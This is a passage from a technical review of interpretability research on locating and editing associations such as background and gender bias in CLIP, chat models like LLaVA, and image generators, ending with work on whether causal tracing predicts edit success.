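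Locate-Then-Correct clearly improves on unedited CLIP, and average accuracy rises too, from 72.3% to 84.1% in the large model. But most of the gain comes from the second step, strengthening the class heads, which adds between 18 and 28 points. Ablating the spurious heads adds between 7 and 13. Strengthening improves accuracy by giving the bird more weight relative to the background, but it doesn't decorrelate the two, because the background's contribution stays the same.

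The random control shows that the choice of heads to strengthen matters, but not that ablating the spurious heads does more than ablating others would. Random heads perform very badly, but the control applies both steps, ablation and strengthening, and doubling a "waterbird" direction in a head that responds to lakes would make the bias worse.

Training still works better if labelled images are available. The contrastive adapter outperforms Locate-Then-Correct at every model size and JTT does so at two of the three, while the plain probe does worse at all three. The best results come from applying Locate-Then-Correct on top of JTT. Locate-Then-Correct also uses labels, because it finds the mismatched images from the background labels of a validation set. When CLIP's own predictions replaced those labels, worst-group accuracy was 61.8% for the base model and about the same as with the labels,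 or slightly better, for the others.

The spurious heads found on Waterbirds were of little help on CounterAnimal's real photographs, where accuracy on the hard ones rose by only 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points for the three models. The other training-free methods that Yeo and colleagues tried, including TextSpan, all lowered that accuracy. These results are roughly what one would expect if much of the drop on CounterAnimal has causes other than the background, but they could also mean that different heads link birds to water and polar bears to snow.

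### The same method on gender

For gender, Yeo and colleagues used GenderBias-VL, a set of synthetic pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. For each picture, CLIP chooses between the right occupation and one dominated by the opposite gender, such as pilot and flight attendant. The bias is the absolute difference in accuracy between pictures of men and women, averaged over occupations. Yeo and colleagues used 25 occupations to find the heads and the other 152 to test the edit. Each cell below gives the bias for the ten most biased occupations, then for all of them.

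| Method | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 74.0 / 16.3 | 54.7 / 12.9 | 67.7 / 15.2 |
| Both steps on random heads | 30.5 / 12.2 | 35.3 / 14.6 | 33.4 / 15.0 |
| Ablation only | 43.9 / 10.9 | 43.7 / 10.7 | 59.5 / 12.4 |
| Strengthening only | 18.2 / 10.7 | 24.8 / 10.3 | 30.3 / 10.6 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 10.0 / 9.4 | 18.0 / 9.8 | 27.4 / 10.1 |

Locate-Then-Correct lowers the average gap for the ten worst occupations from 74.0 to 10.0. Editing random heads also lowers it, to 30.5, which is better than the result of ablating the heads that the method identified. This is probably because the ten were selected for having the largest gaps in the unedited model, so almost any disturbance of the model will shrink their average. The figure for all occupations doesn't have this problem, and there the chosen heads do better than random ones at every model size, though the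 improvement is smaller, from 16.3 to 9.4 in the base model. Ortho-Cali, which projects the text embeddings instead, does slightly better than Locate-Then-Correct on this measure for the two larger models.

A second dataset gives better evidence that the heads are related to gender. Yeo and colleagues ablated the same heads, without searching again, and had CLIP retrieve faces for prompts such as "a photo of an evil person". In the base model, MaxSkew for the top 1,000 faces (multiplied by 100) fell from 31.3 to 16.8, where 69 would mean that all the faces were of one gender. It fell less in the larger models, from 30.1 to 26.2 in one and from 13.3 to 12.0 in the other.

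### A head for the link and a head for the background

Yeo and colleagues claim that CLIP represents the background and its link with the bird in different heads. To find the background head, they asked CLIP to classify the background instead of the bird and looked for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. In the base model, they found a head in layer 11, whereas the spurious head from the bird task was in layer 10.

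They then ablated each head in turn. Without the layer 11 head, CLIP became much worse at naming the background. Removing the layer 10 head did far less damage, and CLIP could still usually choose the right caption when the captions named both bird and background, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". Heat maps for the layer 10 head highlighted both the bird and its surroundings. If this head carries the link between them, an editor could remove the link and keep both concepts, which is the goal of decorrelation.

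A simpler explanation would be that several heads respond to the background, and one of them happens to write along w − l, the direction that separates the two bird captions. Ablating this head would fix many bird errors, and CLIP could still name the background using the other heads, even if no head represented a link between the two concepts. Running the layer 10 head on landscapes without birds could help tell the explanations apart. If it still favoured "waterbird" whenever there was a lake, it would be a background head. TextSpan gives some support to this explanation, since it describes the spurious heads in the base and huge models in terms of backgrounds.

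For gender there was no such separation, as the heads that contributed most to recognising gender were the same ones that linked it to occupations. Yeo and colleagues guess that this is because a background fills more of the image than gender cues do. Ablating these heads removes gender information along with the stereotype, so searches for "a female lawyer" may return worse results.

### Four gender heads on FACET

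Yasser and colleagues looked for gender heads in a large CLIP model using 25,416 real photographs from FACET, covering 42 occupations. They described each occupation and each demographic group with five short texts ("woman", "feminine face", "she" and so on) and averaged their embeddings. For every head and occupation, they averaged the head's output over all photographs of that occupation and compared the result with the averaged text embeddings. A head became a candidate if it matched one demographic group clearly better than the next closest group and had some relation to the occupation.

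This ranking finds heads that represent gender, but those heads may not link gender to jobs. If most photographs of soldiers show men, a head that correctly detects men will match "man" on the soldier photographs. Ablation is needed to show that a head influences the answers.

The search found four heads in the last three layers. Ablating them lowered the average Cramér's V from 0.381 to 0.362. Yasser and colleagues repeated the ablation ten times with random heads from the same layers, and V stayed at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The four heads therefore affect V more than typical heads do. But the comparison is a bit unfair, because the four heads come from thresholds chosen for their effect on V, while the random result is an average of ten draws. A fairer control would search random sets as extensively and report the one that lowers V most.

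The overall effect is small either way, since a fall of 0.019 is 5% of the measured bias. In particular occupations the effect is much bigger:

| Doctors in the photographs | Before: "doctor" | After: "doctor" | Before: "nurse" | After: "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived as men | 37.2% | 38.3% | 39.4% | 36.7% |
| Perceived as women | 13.4% | 29.6% | 78.2% | 55.3% |

One head in the final layer accounts for most of this. Ablating it alone lowers V among doctors from 0.399 to 0.237, and ablating all four lowers it to 0.212. The same head dominates for craftsmen. Ablating all four heads raised the share of women in that class whom CLIP recognised from 31.6% to 41.1%, but lowered the share of men from 41.5% to 38.6%.

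The 5.4-point loss on nurses and the gain on doctors have the same cause. The unedited model used perceived gender to choose between the two jobs, which gave the wrong answer for women doctors but the right one for most women nurses. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, 11 improved, 7 got worse and 1 stayed the same. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the ablation as a diagnosis rather than a way to debias the model.

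The search failed for age. Ablating the three candidate heads changed V for age from 0.224 to 0.222, and among guards, the occupation with the largest age gap, V rose from 0.238 to 0.247. Age bias may be spread over many heads. The failure may also be due to limited data, since only 7 occupations had significant age bias and the guards included just 29 older people, or to the use of texts such as "grown-up", which may not capture well how CLIP represents age. One of the three heads was also the dominant gender head.

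### Units smaller than a head

An attention head usually does more than one thing, so ablating a whole head removes more than necessary. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, split heads into smaller parts. Their method, SITH, applies singular value decomposition to a head's value-output matrix:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of U is a direction that the head reads from its input, the matching column of V is the direction it writes to its output, and the singular value in Σ is the strength of the connection. Each head in the large model has 64 such pairs. To label a writing direction, SITH expresses it as a weighted sum of a few words or phrases, chosen to reconstruct the direction well and to resemble one another. For example, one direction in layer 21 gets "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". The labels depend only on the weights and a dictionary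 of concepts, not on a choice of images as TextSpan's do. They describe what a head can write but not how often it does so.

For Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues used a language model to pick out the directions related to backgrounds, then set their singular values to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, compared with 45.1% when they zeroed the same number of random singular values. Ablating whole heads with TextSpan gave 68.0% in their test, so editing directions instead of heads added only 2.6 points. The same approach did little to suppress unsafe content. When the query was an unsafe caption, the share of searches that retrieved the matching safe image rose from 29.3% to 29.5%. When the query was an unsafe image, the share that retrieved the matching safe caption rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained to suppress unsafe content, reached 46.3% and 62.3%,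 respectively.

Another way to get smaller units is to learn them from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

The one in *From What to How* has 30,000 directions, of which at most 64 are active for any image. The paper then estimates how much each direction matters to a particular answer. The exact test is to set a direction's activation aⱼ to zero and measure how the similarity y between image and caption changes, but this takes a separate run for every direction. Attribution patching approximates all these changes from a single gradient calculation, as aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ.

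*From What to How* contrasts this with the logit lens, which compares a component with the caption as if the component were the whole embedding. This ignores how active the component is in a given image and how it combines with the rest. Working out the gradient shows what is missing. Up to a positive factor that grows with the component's activation, and ignoring a small bias term, a component's effect is

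cos(vⱼ, t) − y · cos(vⱼ, x)

where vⱼ and x now stand for their projections into the shared space and t is the caption's embedding. The logit lens gives only the first term. The second appears because CLIP divides by the length of the embedding, so a component that points the same way as the whole image adds length without bringing the image much closer to the caption.

The criticism also applies to Locate-Then-Correct, which relies on the logit lens, but less strongly than it might seem. Its scores use the head's full output, so they already include the strength of the activation. It also takes the difference between two captions, which turns the second term into (y₁ − y₂) · cos(vⱼ, x), and this is close to zero when the two captions score about the same. The problem is more serious for a single caption, as in retrieval. *From What to How* applies attribution patching only after the last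 transformer block, so its results show which components of the final embedding matter but not where the model computed them.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to trace the computation through the layers. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute network that approximates the model's MLPs. Its encoder turns each MLP's input into a few active features, and its decoder rebuilds each MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. They then use attribution patching to measure how strongly one feature affects another, which gives a graph, or circuit, of the features behind an answer.

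On Waterbirds, they extracted one circuit from images with water backgrounds and one from images with land backgrounds. Features in both circuits presumably concern the birds, so they ablated the features in only one. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. When they ablated features from a sparse autoencoder in the same way, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose to 53%, or 56% with a newer variant.

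These numbers aren't comparable with the zero-shot ones above because Chen and colleagues used a linear classifier trained on CLIP's last layer. *From What to How* found that such classifiers pick up more of a dataset's accidental correlations than captions do. Chen and colleagues also report only the two groups with land backgrounds. An edit that made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often would raise accuracy on the waterbirds and lower it on the landbirds, as they found. Their random control shifted results the other way, to 22% on waterbirds and 100% on landbirds. Without the results for birds over water, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from telling the birds apart better.

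The transcoder method complements the work on heads because it examines the MLPs. The MLPs contribute little to CLIP's embedding directly, but they can matter through what later heads copy from them. The transcoder, however, captures attention only indirectly.

### Chat models

An edit to CLIP's heads affects a chat model such as LLaVA only if it changes the patch vectors. The ablations based on TextSpan and Locate-Then-Correct don't change them, because they alter only what heads contribute to the embedding of the whole image. An edit to a head's weights, as in SITH, can change them if the head comes before the layer the chat model reads from.

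Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied where chat models hold facts that they need to answer questions about images. They tested LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2, a smaller language model, on 9,700 questions with a technique called causal tracing. An example is a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?" The procedure has three steps:

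1. Run the model normally and record the probability of "Seattle" along with all the internal activations.
2. Replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needs the image, and record the new, lower probability.
3. Run the changed question again, but copy the original activations back into a few layers at one position, and see how much of the probability returns.

If the probability of "Seattle" were 0.80 at first, 0.05 after the change and 0.60 with one layer restored, that layer's effect would be 0.55. Earlier work on language models corrupted the input with random noise instead. Basu and colleagues found that this did not work well for LLaVA, because they had to add noise to all 576 visual tokens and could then hardly recover the original answer.

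In LLaVA, the MLPs in the first four layers had the largest effects. When the language model was tested alone on text versions of the questions, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 4 to 7. Questions with a second condition, such as one asking for a film by "this director" from a given year, also involved the middle layers.

This suggests that a chat model retrieves facts about pictured things in its early layers. But the corruption changes only the words of the question, not the image. Restoring an early layer at the position of "this building" may bring back the original words, which lets the model look up the city somewhere else. Part of the early effect could come from restoring the question rather than from a fact stored in those layers.

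Basu and colleagues also traced how information gets from the image to these layers. They measured how much each visual token contributes to the words that refer to the image, and found that most of the contribution came from the last 36 or so tokens, whatever the picture showed. If LLaVA's 576 patches form a 24 by 24 grid read row by row, these tokens are the bottom row and a half of the image. The answer is unlikely to always be at the bottom of the picture, so these tokens probably hold information about the whole scene. Masking the patches that show the pond may therefore not stop it from influencing the answer. However, the measurement tracks attention and does not test what happens if the tokens are removed.

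In the same paper, Basu and colleagues report that editing early layers corrected wrong answers and added rare facts. Their method, MultEdit, calculates a change to a weight matrix in an early MLP, without gradual training, so that the model gives a desired answer.

This is weak evidence that biases can be edited. A fact such as the Space Needle's location links one subject to one answer, so causal tracing can try to restore that answer's probability, and an edit succeeds if the answer changes. The link between doctors and men is a tendency across many images of different people, so it can't be seen in a single answer. To locate it, a researcher could trace the difference between the probabilities of "doctor" and "nurse" on pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's gender. The edit would then have to shrink that difference and leave the model able to say whether the person is a man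 or a woman.

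## Locating associations in text-to-image generators

Causal tracing also works on image generators, but they output a picture rather than an answer whose probability can fall and recover. Researchers therefore need a way to score whether the picture still shows what the prompt asked for. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to score the pictures.

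### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

The method uses the same three runs as in chat models. For the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the first is a clean run. The second, a corrupted run, adds random noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", so the picture loses his style. The third, a restored run, keeps the noise but copies one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

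If the style comes back, the layer counts as causal. The score is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the original caption c:

effect = |CLIPScore(restored, c) − CLIPScore(corrupted, c)|

The corrupted picture is the same for every layer, so the restored picture's score is enough to rank the layers. To set a threshold, people looked at pictures from ten prompts per attribute and marked the layers that restored the attribute. The threshold was the lowest average score among the layers that restored it for all ten prompts. Basu and colleagues then applied the threshold to 168 prompts about objects, 560 about styles, 560 about colours and 56 about actions. They left out counting because Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong number of objects even without corruption.

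Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a UNet, a network that shrinks the image representation in its down-blocks and enlarges it in its up-blocks, with a mid-block in between. It has 70 layers of several types. ResNet layers process neighbouring locations together, self-attention layers move information between image locations, and cross-attention layers bring in information from the prompt.

Many of these layers could restore a picture, especially in the up-blocks, and which layers worked depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A ResNet layer in the second down-block restored objects, and a feedforward layer in the same block restored colours. The cross-attention layer in the mid-block restored actions such as running. The other cross-attention layers seemed unimportant, which surprised Basu and colleagues because the prompt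 enters the UNet through cross-attention.

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Of its 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer was causal, and only at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in this example). This held for all four attributes and in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger text encoder. Changing this layer's weights removed concepts from the pictures, while the same change to any of the other 11 self-attention layers had little effect.

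The first self-attention layer could produce this result by only passing the artist's name along, without storing what Van Gogh's paintings look like. The noise goes into the word embeddings, and this layer is the first to process them, so restoring it may repair the word before the rest of the encoder uses it. By the time a later layer runs, the tokens after "Gogh" have already picked up some of the noise, so restoring that layer at one token may come too late. The weight edits don't rule out this explanation, since changing a name early on would also change the picture.

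### Newer models without a single location

A year later, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer generators. The single causal layer in the text encoder was absent from both SD-XL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, and DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder. The UNet results also changed, with only about 5% of layers causal in SD-XL and none strongly causal in DeepFloyd.

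The paper concludes that a single causal layer appears only when a generator uses one CLIP text encoder by itself. SD-XL has two CLIP encoders, so restoring a layer in one presumably leaves the noise in the other. In T5, each token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which spreads information about the subject over more tokens, so restoring only the last subject token may not be enough. The 2023 finding describes the early Stable Diffusion models, not how generators store concepts in general.

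### LocoGen

The 2024 paper also introduces LocoGen, which changes the prompt that some cross-attention layers receive. Normally, every cross-attention layer gets the same encoded prompt. LocoGen gives a few neighbouring layers a different one. For example, most layers might get "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while those few get "a painting". If the picture loses the Van Gogh style, those few layers control that style.

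With M cross-attention layers and a window of m adjacent layers, there are M − m + 1 windows to try. SD-XL has 70 such layers, so a window of three gives 68 candidates, compared with 54,740 if the three layers did not have to be adjacent. For styles and objects, LocoGen picks the window whose images match the original prompt least. For facts, such as who the US president is, it feeds the window the updated answer ("Joe Biden") and picks the one whose images match that answer best. It uses the smallest window that passes a threshold. Searching only adjacent layers keeps the number of candidates small, but it would miss control split between distant layers.

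A few layers can have a visible effect partly because generators amplify the prompt's influence. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(z, c) + α (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

Here z is the noisy latent, c is the encoded prompt and α is the strength of the exaggeration. Swapping the prompt in a few layers changes the combined prediction 1 + α times as much as it changes the prediction ε(z, c).

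The table shows where each window of controlling layers begins. The windows are two or three layers wide in the Stable Diffusion models and three to five in SD-XL. OpenJourney is a similar model fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, Midjourney.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
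| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | varies with the prompt | 12 (US president), 6 (British monarch) |

The paper's list for Stable Diffusion 1.5 numbers the key and value matrices separately, which gives 32 entries for 16 cross-attention layers. If the results use the same numbering, "layers" 8 and 9 are the two matrices of one layer. Anyone who wants to edit at these locations would need to know which numbering the results use.

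Basu and colleagues argue that architecture matters more than training data in determining where associations are located, because the locations in OpenJourney match those in Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, OpenJourney was fine-tuned from a trained model, and fine-tuning may leave that model's organisation in place. Training the same architecture from scratch on different data would be a stronger test.

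Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, each with one picture from the ordinary model and one made with the prompt swapped in the layers LocoGen had found, and confirmed that the attribute had changed in 92.58% of cases. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers then traced style to individual neurons. They compared the outputs of the key and value matrices for prompts with and without an artist's name, ranked the neurons by the difference, and switched off the top ones. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons removed artists' styles. Switching off more removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse, probably because the same neurons carry other attributes.

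DeepFloyd is the main exception. If Van Gogh and Monet have different locations, an editor can't look up a single location for "style". The association between doctors and men might likewise have a different location from the one between nurses and women, so each would need its own search. Even after the controlling layers in DeepFloyd were found, changing their weights was ineffective.

### Why the two methods disagree about cross-attention

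Causal tracing found most cross-attention layers unimportant, but LocoGen found that a few of them control what the generator draws. The 2024 LocoGen paper says that causal tracing measures indirect effects and LocoGen measures direct effects. The two results are compatible, probably because the methods test different things. Causal tracing tests whether one clean layer is enough to restore a style while the other layers still work from a corrupted prompt, whereas LocoGen tests whether the style survives when a few layers no longer receive the part of the prompt that describes it.

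A made-up example shows how both can be right. Suppose the style appears if the 16 cross-attention layers together supply at least 7 units of "Van Gogh". Two neighbouring layers normally supply 3 units each, and the other 14 supply 4 units in total. Restoring one of the two gives only 3 units, so causal tracing finds no effect. Swapping the prompt in both leaves 4 units, so the style disappears and LocoGen identifies the two layers as controlling it. The two layers are necessary for the style but not sufficient, because together they supply only 6 of the 7 units needed.

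ResNet layers can be sufficient for a different reason. Their outputs include image features from earlier layers. In the clean run, those features come from a half-finished picture that already contains the object, so copying them into the corrupted run at every step is a bit like pasting in a sketch of the finished picture.

An experiment in the 2023 paper fits this explanation. Basu and colleagues replaced the whole encoded prompt with random noise in every cross-attention layer after a ResNet layer in the second down-block. Restoring only that ResNet layer's activations still brought the object back. The activations must therefore contain enough information to draw the object, but the weights that produced this information could be in earlier layers. The explanation fits the first self-attention layer less well, because restoring it brought back style even though few layers come before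 it. After a few denoising steps, however, the clean picture this layer processes would already show the style.

"Direct" is also used more loosely here than for CLIP. A CLIP head's direct contribution goes straight into the final embedding. When LocoGen changes the prompt at certain cross-attention layers, the effect still passes through later layers and denoising steps. LocoGen therefore measures the total effect of the change, which is useful for editing but doesn't isolate those layers' direct contribution.

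### Diffusion transformers

Many newer generators replace the UNet with a diffusion transformer, a stack of transformer blocks. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three of these models: PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. PixArt-α and SANA read the encoded prompt through cross-attention. FLUX keeps the prompt in a separate branch, updates it from block to block, and lets it interact with the image in shared attention layers.

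Their method ranks the blocks by how much the concept's words contribute to the image. For image location i and prompt token j, the contribution within a block is

contribution(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ aₕ(i, j) · vₕ(j) Wₕ ‖

where aₕ(i, j) is the attention weight in head h, vₕ(j) is the token's value vector and Wₕ is the head's output matrix. The attention weight alone could be misleading, because a location may attend strongly to a token that passes on very little. Zarei and colleagues average the contributions over image locations, random seeds and prompts, and select the K blocks with the highest scores.

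A high contribution doesn't prove that a block matters, so the researchers test the selected blocks by giving them a different prompt, as LocoGen does. When the original prompt is "the Batman walking through a desert", the selected blocks get "a character walking through a desert" instead. In FLUX, the researchers run the model once with each prompt and copy the text branch's input to the selected blocks from the neutral run into the Batman run. They then use CLIP to measure how well the picture matches the concept, ask LLaVA whether the picture shows it, and use a separate style-comparison model for artists.

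Swapping the prompt in two of FLUX's 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. LLaVA's answers showed a much larger drop for characters, celebrities and famous places than for animals. This suggests that FLUX spreads its processing of animals across more blocks, which could make concepts such as ducks harder to edit. The neutral prompts may explain part of the difference, because "an animal standing on a mountain cliff" could still produce a panther, while "a character" is unlikely to produce Batman.

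Results also vary within a category. In PixArt-α, changing four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12. Zarei and colleagues suggest that abstract styles occupy fewer blocks than detailed ones. But they got this idea by asking GPT-4o to look for a pattern in artists already grouped by number of blocks, so it still needs an independent test.

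To check the ranking, they tried every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α, including runs that wrap around from the last block to the first. The best run lowered the CLIP score for style from 0.2255 to 0.2023, while the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.2061. The style-comparison score fell from 0.8481 to 0.7669 with the best run and to 0.7781 with the highest-ranked blocks. The highest-ranked blocks therefore had about 85% of the best run's effect, and finding them was 28 times faster. However, the blocks with the largest contributions are not always those with the largest effect on the picture.

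Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark generator exists in which a concept's true location is known, so they can compare localisation methods only with each other. They suggest building synthetic tests with known locations. Their method also can't determine how many blocks a concept needs without outside scores such as CLIP's. This matters because a ranking of blocks always has a top five, even if the concept is spread evenly over the whole model.

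### Visual autoregressive models

Visual autoregressive models don't remove noise step by step. They first predict a very coarse version of the picture and then add finer detail at a series of scales. At each scale, the model predicts all the image tokens at once from the prompt and the coarser scales. The probability of the whole picture r given the prompt y is a product over the scales:

p(r | y) = Πₛ p(rₛ | r₁, …, rₛ₋₁, y)

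In visual autoregressive models, the same layer processes the picture several times, with more positions each time. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, therefore locate concepts by combination of layer, scale and position. They score each combination using nearly the same contribution score as Zarei and colleagues, average the scores over many prompts, and select the top 5%. Then they swap in a neutral prompt at those combinations or restrict fine-tuning to them.

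Their controls are more informative than a comparison with the unedited model alone. The table gives CLIP scores for Infinity, an image model that works at ten scales, averaged over 500 prompts. A successful intervention lowers the CLIP score for the target concept and leaves the score for the background unchanged.

| Combinations changed | Match with target | Match with background |
|---|---|---|
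| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

Changing the top combinations lowers the target score by 0.099, about three times as much as changing random ones. This is good evidence that the score picks out places that affect the concept. It is puzzling, though, that changing random combinations damages the background. If the intervention only swaps prompts, the background should hardly change, because both prompts describe the same one. The damage would make more sense if the test fine-tuned the model at those places.

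The locations are also stable. Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of combinations as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the same concept, the average overlap was 89.6% across random seeds and 83.7% across prompts. Between different concepts it was 4.4%, little more than the 2.6% or so expected from two random 5% samples. But the examples were Van Gogh's style, Batman, nudity and the Eiffel Tower, which have little to do with one another.

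Jiang and colleagues tested whether scale, layer and position all matter by fine-tuning Infinity to remove nudity and restricting the changes in different ways. A detector found nudity 211 times in pictures from the original model. This fell to 159 when they chose where to make changes by scale alone, 96 by layer alone, 87 by both, and 75 when they also used position. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 82. Layer seems to be more informative than scale, and adding position helps a little more.

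Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the targeted signal lies in the important layers at the two coarsest scales, which the model generates before it fills in details. These scales also set the general layout, so they probably influence many things besides the target concept. The researchers also swapped prompts at the nudity locations while generating pictures for ordinary captions. This raised FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 29.3 to 52.4. Either the locations also serve harmless concepts, or the neutral replacement text didn't suit those captions.

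### Single concepts and links between them

All four studies locate single concepts, such as a style, an object or a character. None of them measures where one concept makes the generator draw another, which an editor needs to know to decorrelate the two.

Factual associations come closest to the links between concepts that this report covers. For "the President of the United States", Stable Diffusion drew Donald Trump, so it had linked an office to a person. LocoGen found layers where supplying the name "Joe Biden" changes who appears. This shows where a new name can override Trump, but not where the model links the office to him.

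In the 2023 paper, Basu and colleagues edited the one causal layer in the text encoder so that "Eiffel Tower" would produce the Taj Mahal. Prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The edit had changed what the model drew for the words "Eiffel Tower" but not the link from Paris to the tower. Similarly, if a model draws a pond behind a duck when the prompt mentions only the duck, an edit to the word "pond" may leave the pond in the picture.

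Jiang and colleagues warn that highly correlated concepts may share pathways, which would make them hard to locate separately. Their overlap measure could be applied to "duck" and "pond", but a large overlap wouldn't prove that one causes the other, because both might just affect the overall layout at the coarsest scales.

The usual measure, the average CLIP score, is also unsuitable for finding a link. Pictures of male and female doctors should match "a photo of a doctor" about equally well, so the score could stay the same while the share of men changed completely. A better test would adapt LocoGen by giving a few layers the prompt "a photo of a person" and the rest "a photo of a doctor". If the share of men moved toward one half and the pictures still showed doctors, those few layers would be candidates for the link's location.

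Testing 68 windows in SD-XL with 100 pictures each would take 6,800 pictures per occupation. Even if no window had an effect, about three would differ from the expected share by more than two standard errors by chance, so the best candidates would need a second test with new pictures.

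## What localisation evidence should show before an edit

Researchers often say that a head, layer or block "stores" an association, but the experiments behind such claims differ a lot, and some are more useful to an editor than others. For example, if an editor suspects that a CLIP head links ducks to water, saying that the link is stored there could mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of "stored here"

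The claim that an attention head in CLIP encodes the background could mean only that the head's output contains information about the background. An editor can test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the background from the head's output, then scoring the probe on new photographs. A TextSpan label for the head is similar evidence. Neither the probe's score nor the label shows that CLIP uses the information when it classifies a bird in the photograph.

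The information may also pass through the head on its way to the answer. The editor can test this with restoration, as in causal tracing, by running CLIP on a duck in a forest, copying in the head's output from the same duck on a pond, and checking whether the score for "waterbird" rises. If it does, the head carries something that affects the answer, but it may only be relaying what an earlier layer computed. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced chat models that read images and found that the image tokens with large causal effects often lie outside the region of interest. An editor who assumes that a pond influences the answer through the pond's own patches may therefore change the wrong ones.

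A third meaning is control, where changing the head changes the answer. Ablation tests this, and so does LocoGen's method of giving some layers a different prompt. But a head or layer can control an output without storing the information behind it.

The hardest claim to establish is that particular weights hold the association, meaning the model would lack it if training had left only those weights different. The best evidence would come from swapping in weights from an otherwise identical model that never learned the association. Nobody has such a model to match a finished one like CLIP, so researchers usually edit the weights and treat a successful edit as confirmation.

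### Causal tracing against edit success

The main challenge to that practice comes from research on language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers where causal tracing finds a fact. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and 652 facts it completed correctly, such as which country a city is in.

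They ran causal tracing on each fact with noise on the subject's words, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

Here p is the probability of the true answer. They then edited the same fact at one layer with ROME, a method that treats a weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory. The matrix turns a key vector k, which represents the subject, into a value vector v, which represents what the model knows about it. ROME makes a small change Δ so that the same key gives a new value:

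(W + Δ) k = v*

The new value v* is chosen to make the model give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The rewrite score measures how far the edit moves the probability q of the false answer toward 1:

rewrite score = (q_after − q_before) / (1 − q_before)

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were not easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero at most other layers. A regression using only the choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

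These two percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves very little for the tracing effect to explain.

However, Hase and colleagues also tried edits that succeed less uniformly. Besides ROME, they used MEMIT, which spreads a change over several layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. They also varied the goal of the edit:

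1. Give the false answer, as before.
2. Give the answer that the model produced when its input was noised.
3. Make the true answer less likely.
4. Make the true answer more likely.
5. Give the true answer even when the input is noised, which they call fact forcing.

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained. Adding the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2%. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where the tracing effect added about 3%. Fact forcing is the edit most like causal tracing, because both are meant to recover the true answer from a noised input. The overall finding also held with another dataset, with GPT2-XL, and when the researchers located facts by setting representations to zero.

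ROME's equation may explain why an edit can work where tracing finds little. The equation doesn't require Wk to have contained the old answer. The edit needs only a key that identifies the subject and later layers that pass the new value on. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and they leave the question open.

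The study shows only that a strong tracing effect for a particular fact is not a reason to expect a better edit at that layer. It doesn't show that traced layers are bad places to edit. ROME's usual layer was chosen from average tracing results, and edits there almost always work. Tracing also helped researchers decide to edit at the last word of the subject. Hase and colleagues warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. These could include a link between ducks and water, which is a tendency across many pictures.

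### Later tests in language and multimodal models

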